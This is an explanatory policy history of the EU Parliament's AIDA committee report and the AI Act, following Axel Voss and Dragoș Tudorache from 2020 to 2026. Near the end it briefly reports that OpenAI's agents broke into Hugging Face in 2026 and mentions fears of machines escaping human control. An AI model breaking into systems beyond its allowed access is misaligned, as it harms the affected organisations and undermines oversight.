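In paragraph 151, Voss called on police to make full use of digital technology against serious crime, including "real-time facial recognition in select locations". He thought carefully developed algorithms might be more efficient and more neutral than human officers. In the longer version, he warned of "grave consequences" if the EU limited police technology while organised crime was becoming more sophisticated and more violent. He proposed treating police AI as high-risk, with safeguards but no further restrictions.

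The committee replaced all this with one sentence on the importance of using AI against crime and a longer paragraph on the misuse of AI. Members used that paragraph to ask for human oversight and a means of redress for people subject to AI decisions. The words "facial recognition" now appear only in the title of a study in the preamble. Members even replaced them with "image recognition" in a passage that only describes what narrow AI can do.

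They did not call for a ban either. This is close to Ansip's suggestion in February to leave the argument for later. Bertuzzi listed police use of AI among the things Voss got through. This is fair for the general endorsement, but Voss lost the specific use he had asked for.

### Data protection

Voss objected to the GDPR throughout the official draft. He blamed it for delays in medical research and wrote that self-learning AI conflicted with some of its basic principles, including purpose limitation and data minimisation. Purpose limitation limits how organisations can reuse personal data they collected for another purpose, and data minimisation requires them to collect no more than they need. Both principles do conflict with AI development, because developers often want to reuse old data and AI systems usually improve with more data.

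Voss proposed remedies only in the longer version, where he called for a "limited revision" of the GDPR that would replace or reinterpret these principles. He wanted "data sovereignty" instead of data minimisation, so that users would decide how others could use their data. He also proposed a separate chapter on health and wanted the law to state clearly that data protection is not an absolute right. These changes seem more than "limited", since they would have rewritten some of the regulation's central ideas.

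According to Bertuzzi, members from the left to the centre insisted on removing the calls for reform. In the final text they asked for uniform application of the existing GDPR, better-equipped data protection authorities and more guidance for researchers and companies. They conceded that legal uncertainty sometimes delayed medical research, but attributed this to uneven application and not to the regulation itself.

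### A digital committee with real powers

AIDA could not legislate, and Voss wanted a successor that could. In paragraph 158 he wrote that Parliament needed "an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers". He explained in the longer version that this committee would last one full five-year parliamentary term, draw members from all the standing committees and handle all digital legislation.

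Voss wanted a new committee because he thought standing committees fight over subjects like AI, which belong to several of them at once, and that these fights delay laws. The final report does not propose one. Members instead asked Parliament, the Commission and the Council to handle conflicts over competence better. Many of them also sat on the standing committees that would have lost work to the new one, which may help explain their reluctance.

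### Smaller changes

The other groups altered many more passages, mostly to add safeguards.

| Subject | Voss's draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance at work | A cause for concern | Condemned; employers should not be allowed to do it |
| Scoring of citizens | Wrong if unrestricted, on a large scale and by public authorities | Wrong in any form, including by companies |
| Bias | Efforts to remove it completely are "frequently misguided" | Complete removal is not always possible, but the EU should reduce bias |
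| Checks before sale | Developers assess their own systems | Outside bodies also assess them |
| Cyberattacks | Consider AI counter-strikes on repeat offenders | Some offensive means, within international law |
| Military AI | Exempt from civilian AI law | Separate from civilian AI, under strict human control |

The report also grew from 165 numbered paragraphs to 304. Reports often grow when negotiators merge amendments, because adding a rival's sentence is easier than persuading the rival to drop it. Longer reports are harder to use, and this one contains support for both light regulation and strict safeguards.

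### The votes

On 22 March 2022, the committee first adopted every compromise amendment, and the amendments that these replaced lapsed, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022). That afternoon it approved the whole report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions.

All the members of the EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, Renew and the Greens who voted were in favour, as were two members without a group. Barrena and Sandra Pereira of The Left voted against. The three ECR members and the three members of Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, abstained. Voss had won over the Socialists and Greens, who had disliked his original draft, but lost the support of the conservatives, who might have preferred it.

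The European Parliament reports that it adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. About 78% of those voting supported it, compared with 91% for Voss's liability resolution in 2020.

By then Voss had taken up much of the compromise language. After the committee vote he said that the EU had a "unique chance to promote a human-centric and trustworthy approach", as Bertuzzi reported. But he had not changed his mind about Europe's position. The rapporteur writes the explanatory statement at the end of a report, and members do not vote on it. Voss kept his nearly unchanged, including a claim the committee had struck from the resolution, that the EU met none of the preconditions for making full use of AI. In his speech to the plenary he again warned that Europe could become a digital colony.

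## Did the committee lead to their work on the AI Act?

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, seven months after AIDA first met. That day, Tudorache welcomed it as "ambitious and far-reaching", according to IEU Monitoring. He wanted Parliament to cut unnecessary burdens on start-ups, small firms and industry and, "even more importantly", to strengthen people's protection when companies or public authorities use AI.

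Voss objected to the proposal's likely costs and reach. In an undated statement on his website, he warned that the proposal would overlap with laws on online services, machinery and medical devices. He also thought developers might have to assess the same system twice, once under the GDPR and once under the AI Act. Voss (2022) asked for a new estimate of the costs in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*.

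The Commission had estimated that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. Voss replied that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. The two figures measure different things, since a school's timetable software does not become high-risk just because education is on the list. But Voss also made the fair criticism that the study behind the Commission's estimate had only assumed the 10% figure and had called the true share unknown.

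His figures on cost have a similar weakness. He estimated that a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to make sure its products comply with the rules, would cost €400,000 or more. An average small or medium-sized firm has a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million, he wrote, so the expense would cut its profit by 40%. That would happen only once, and only to a firm that made high-risk AI and had no such procedures already. Still, €400,000 is a lot of money for a start-up writing recruitment software, and according to the Commission's own study, the cost might keep newcomers out.

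### Seven months without a lead committee

Parliament could not begin work on the proposal until it decided which committee would lead. The plan was for the internal market committee (IMCO) to lead alone. In October 2021 several other committees were still objecting to this plan, and a suggested solution seemed to have restarted the dispute, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). On 1 December the leaders of the political groups divided the lead between IMCO and the civil liberties committee (LIBE), Table.Media reported the next day.

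Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) later used the delay as an example. Committees fought over the AI Act again in late 2025, when the Commission wanted to amend it, and Parliament again gave the lead to IMCO and LIBE, according to Bertuzzi's *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* (2025).

The settlement mattered to Tudorache, who sat on LIBE. A profile on the OECD's AI website, *Dragoș Tudorache*, does not list IMCO among his committees. If IMCO had kept sole control of the file, he would very likely not have led the work, even if he had chaired AIDA well.

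LIBE chose Tudorache as its rapporteur and IMCO chose Brando Benifei. The two committees held their first joint discussion on 25 January 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). AIDA closed on 23 March, so Tudorache was both its chair and a co-rapporteur on the AI Act for about two months, perhaps longer.

### Did chairing AIDA win Tudorache the post?

Tudorache described his path to the AI Act in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS in the second half of 2022. He said an article he read as Romania's interior minister had first interested him in AI. In Parliament he pushed for the creation of AIDA, chaired it and then "pitched" to be rapporteur. He gave these events in order but didn't say that chairing AIDA got him the job. He called AIDA "a good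 place to educate ourselves as legislators" and admitted that he didn't know much about the technical side.

The committee must have helped Tudorache, though. By December 2021 he had spent more than a year in hearings on AI and had met American lawmakers working on it. Dan Nechita, who ran his office, covered both AIDA and the AI Act, according to Lexxion's *Dan F. Nechita*. During the seven-month dispute, when the standing committees could not start negotiating, Tudorache was still speaking publicly about AI as AIDA's chair.

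However, political groups bargain over these posts. Just before the settlement, Table.Media's *Apéro* (2021) complained that Parliament often doesn't put the people with the necessary expertise first when it picks rapporteurs, because a report brings profile and power. Two weeks later, the industry committee's advisory report on the act went to the EPP, "as expected" according to Table.Media, and Eva Maydell got the job. The Socialists and Renew had the two lead posts by then, so this looks like the groups sharing out posts as usual.

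AIDA probably mattered more inside Renew. Once the group had secured LIBE's half of the file, it needed a LIBE member who knew about AI and wanted the work, and Tudorache was the obvious candidate.

Voss, who wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on the act, had sat on AIDA too, as had Benifei and Maydell. AIDA may have prepared them for the work, or they may have joined it because they already wanted to work on AI. The second explanation fits Tudorache rather well. He dated his entry into the AI debate to 2019, a year before AIDA existed, in an interview in Burcă's *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism and clear rules*.

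### How much of AIDA's report reached the act?

Several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi in March 2022 that people should not exaggerate the link between AIDA's non-binding report and the AI Act. They expected much tougher negotiations over the law.

Bertuzzi also reported an accusation that Voss was trying to connect the two files. The accusation had some basis, since Voss's website presented the AIDA report alongside his objections to the act, and the report contained advice for the act's negotiators. But it is a little unfair, because Parliament had announced in April 2021 that AIDA's debate would feed into its work on the law. His accusers presumably worried that he would treat the report as if it had settled the argument.

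Part of AIDA's advice appears in Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss report adopted in European Parliament committee*. Tudorache, who chaired the committee, soon departed from that advice.

| Question | AIDA's report | Tudorache as co-rapporteur | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | In line with other OECD democracies | As broad as possible at first, then close to the OECD's | Close to the OECD's |
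| Enforcement at EU level | A board of authorities, not "an expensive new European agency" | A central body with its own experts | A board, and an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Checks before sale | Outside bodies as well as developers | Developers assess their own systems | Developers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves |

Tudorache's position on checks before sale was closer to Voss's original draft than to the text AIDA adopted. He told CSIS that outside certification was an extra burden on companies. On enforcement, he had learned a different lesson from the GDPR. He said companies had received interpretations of it that varied by country, and he doubted that 27 governments could each compete with private employers for AI experts.

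Tudorache agreed with the committee's report on regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision and can make mistakes without breaking the law. That is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the Commission's proposal already included them. His diplomacy is a better example of what carried over from the committee. He wanted the OECD's definition of AI partly because Europe's allies used it, and he argued that the EU and the US should agree on values and technical standards even if their laws differed.

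### High-risk uses

As chair, Tudorache had put a wide range of AI in the high-risk category. The first draft that he and Benifei wrote, which members debated on 11 May 2022, expanded the Commission's list to include systems that parties use to sway voters, systems intended for children and systems that can write informative or scientific articles, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

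Yet later that year Tudorache told CSIS that 80 to 90% of AI would not be regulated at all. He also wanted to exclude industrial AI, such as software that spots rust on machine parts, because it does not affect anyone's individual interests. This sounds a lot like Voss, who had told AIDA that most AI was harmless.

By May 2023, Parliament's negotiators had put the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms on the list of high-risk uses. But they had also agreed that a system must pose a "significant" risk to count as high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. In the final act, Parliament and the governments kept credit scoring, life and health insurance, and systems for influencing elections on the list but dropped the recommendation systems. They also kept an exemption for listed uses that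 pose no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

### Facial recognition

In 2020 Tudorache had only declined to rule out a ban, but in May 2022 he asked members to prohibit predictive policing, which uses software to predict crimes or who will commit them. It was members of Benifei's group, the Socialists and Democrats, who announced amendments against biometric recognition in public places, according to Agence Europe.

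A year later the two committees backed a ban on using such systems in public in real time. Police could still search recorded footage to prosecute serious crimes if a court agreed, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023), Voss said he wanted exceptions for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and investigating crimes. Parliament kept the ban in June 2023, when it adopted its negotiating position with 499 votes in favour, according to Parliament.

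The governments then won most of this back. Under the final act, police may use real-time facial recognition to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent imminent threats and to find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation. These exceptions are close to the ones Voss had asked for, but he deserves little credit for them, because the Commission had proposed similar ones in 2021 and the governments insisted on them.

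### General-purpose models

Tudorache changed his mind most about general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. In May 2022 he assured companies selling general-purpose systems that they would not bear any "regulatory burden". His reasoning, he told CSIS, was that a developer who only writes the basic code has not yet created a risk, so the duties should fall on whoever trains it with data and gives it a risky purpose.

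OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Agence Europe reported that by the following May, Tudorache and Benifei had a text requiring developers of foundation models, the large models behind such products, to document their work or face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's proposal had not covered these models. Deirdre Clune, who negotiated for the EPP in IMCO, said her group had wanted rules for them from the start. Under the final act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some relief for open-source ones. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

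AIDA had done little to prepare Tudorache for this. Its members had described AI as narrow and specialised, and had agreed with the Commission that risk depends on use. Judging risk by use works well for a program that ranks job applicants, but much less well for a model that can write software, answer medical questions and draft propaganda, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

### Voss's part in the negotiations

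Voss was rapporteur on the AI Act for the legal affairs committee, JURI, which gave an opinion and had exclusive powers over certain parts of the Act. He also negotiated on the Act for the EPP in LIBE.

On 28 March 2022, six days after AIDA's final vote, Voss told JURI that the law should not cover traditional software or classify too many systems as high-risk. He also returned to the GDPR, although AIDA's members had just removed his calls to reform it. The French liberal Pascal Durand, speaking for a colleague, objected that Voss's text would open up citizens' data without their consent, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. Whether or not Voss wanted to link the two files, as he was accused of doing, he certainly used arguments from one in the other.

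Soon afterwards, Voss told Mangin about his alternative in *'AI Act', Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR*. He suggested that a system should be high-risk only if its developer intended it for a critical use in a critical field, which would exclude vehicle navigation, for example. He also hoped that sandboxes could become "freer zones" that made up for some of the GDPR's restrictions. The "significant risk" test of 2023 moved partway towards his view of high risk, though other members also wanted a narrower category.

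Voss supported the compromise in May 2023 but complained that some people had a "fear-driven approach" to AI. He later worried about how the law would work in practice. Voss (2024) asked the Commission to publish its guidelines at least six months before the relevant duties took effect, so that companies across the EU would have one interpretation to follow.

### The liability law that never came

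Voss had less success with liability, the subject of his 2020 resolution. In March 2022 he complained that the Commission wanted to settle developers' duties first and discuss who pays for harm only later. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that September. It would have made fault easier to prove, but it omitted the strict liability for high-risk systems that Parliament had requested.

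Voss became Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI liability directive. He began consulting industry in February 2025, the same month the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, Kroet (2025) reports that Voss called the planned withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and predicted a patchwork of 27 national systems that would suit only the largest companies. The technology industry thought the revised law on defective products was enough, while consumer groups wanted the directive.

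Voss often warned against overregulation, but he wanted a liability directive in addition to the AI Act. He argued that the Act imposes duties in advance, whereas liability rules apply only once AI has hurt someone. The Commission withdrew the directive anyway. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that by October 2026 Voss, Benifei and several other members were again arguing that the law had gaps.

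### Where the two men are now

Tudorache left Parliament in 2024, although the OECD's profile still lists him as a member. He joined the private office of Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, as diplomatic adviser, according to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile*. Tudorache and Séjourné had sat together in Renew and on AIDA. The European Commission lists Tudorache's responsibilities as economic security, technological sovereignty, trade and relations with the US and China, and he also follows digital policy and defence.

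In the May 2026 interview, Tudorache still defended the AI Act. He compared it to safety rules for cars and aircraft, which had not stopped those industries from innovating. He also recalled that social media companies had promised under a voluntary code to act against terrorist propaganda but, in his view, had not done enough.

Voss is still in Parliament. In 2026 he was the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE for the amendments to the AI Act, and Benifei had the same role for the Socialists in IMCO, according to Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Members approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments postponed some duties, removed overlapping rules on machinery and banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

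The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and some industrial AI is exempt, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Both men had wanted something similar in 2022, when Voss complained about the overlap with machinery law and Tudorache tried to keep industrial AI out of the act.

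In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Voss accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), he said that enforcement of the act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission had neglected liability. He had treated machines escaping human control as a hypothetical fear in his AIDA draft, but he now wanted the Commission to do more to enforce rules meant to prevent it.

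On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It has since asked companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, how they comply. But the safety unit of its AI Office has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Uuk. The act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the Commission could punish a breach like the one at Hugging Face.
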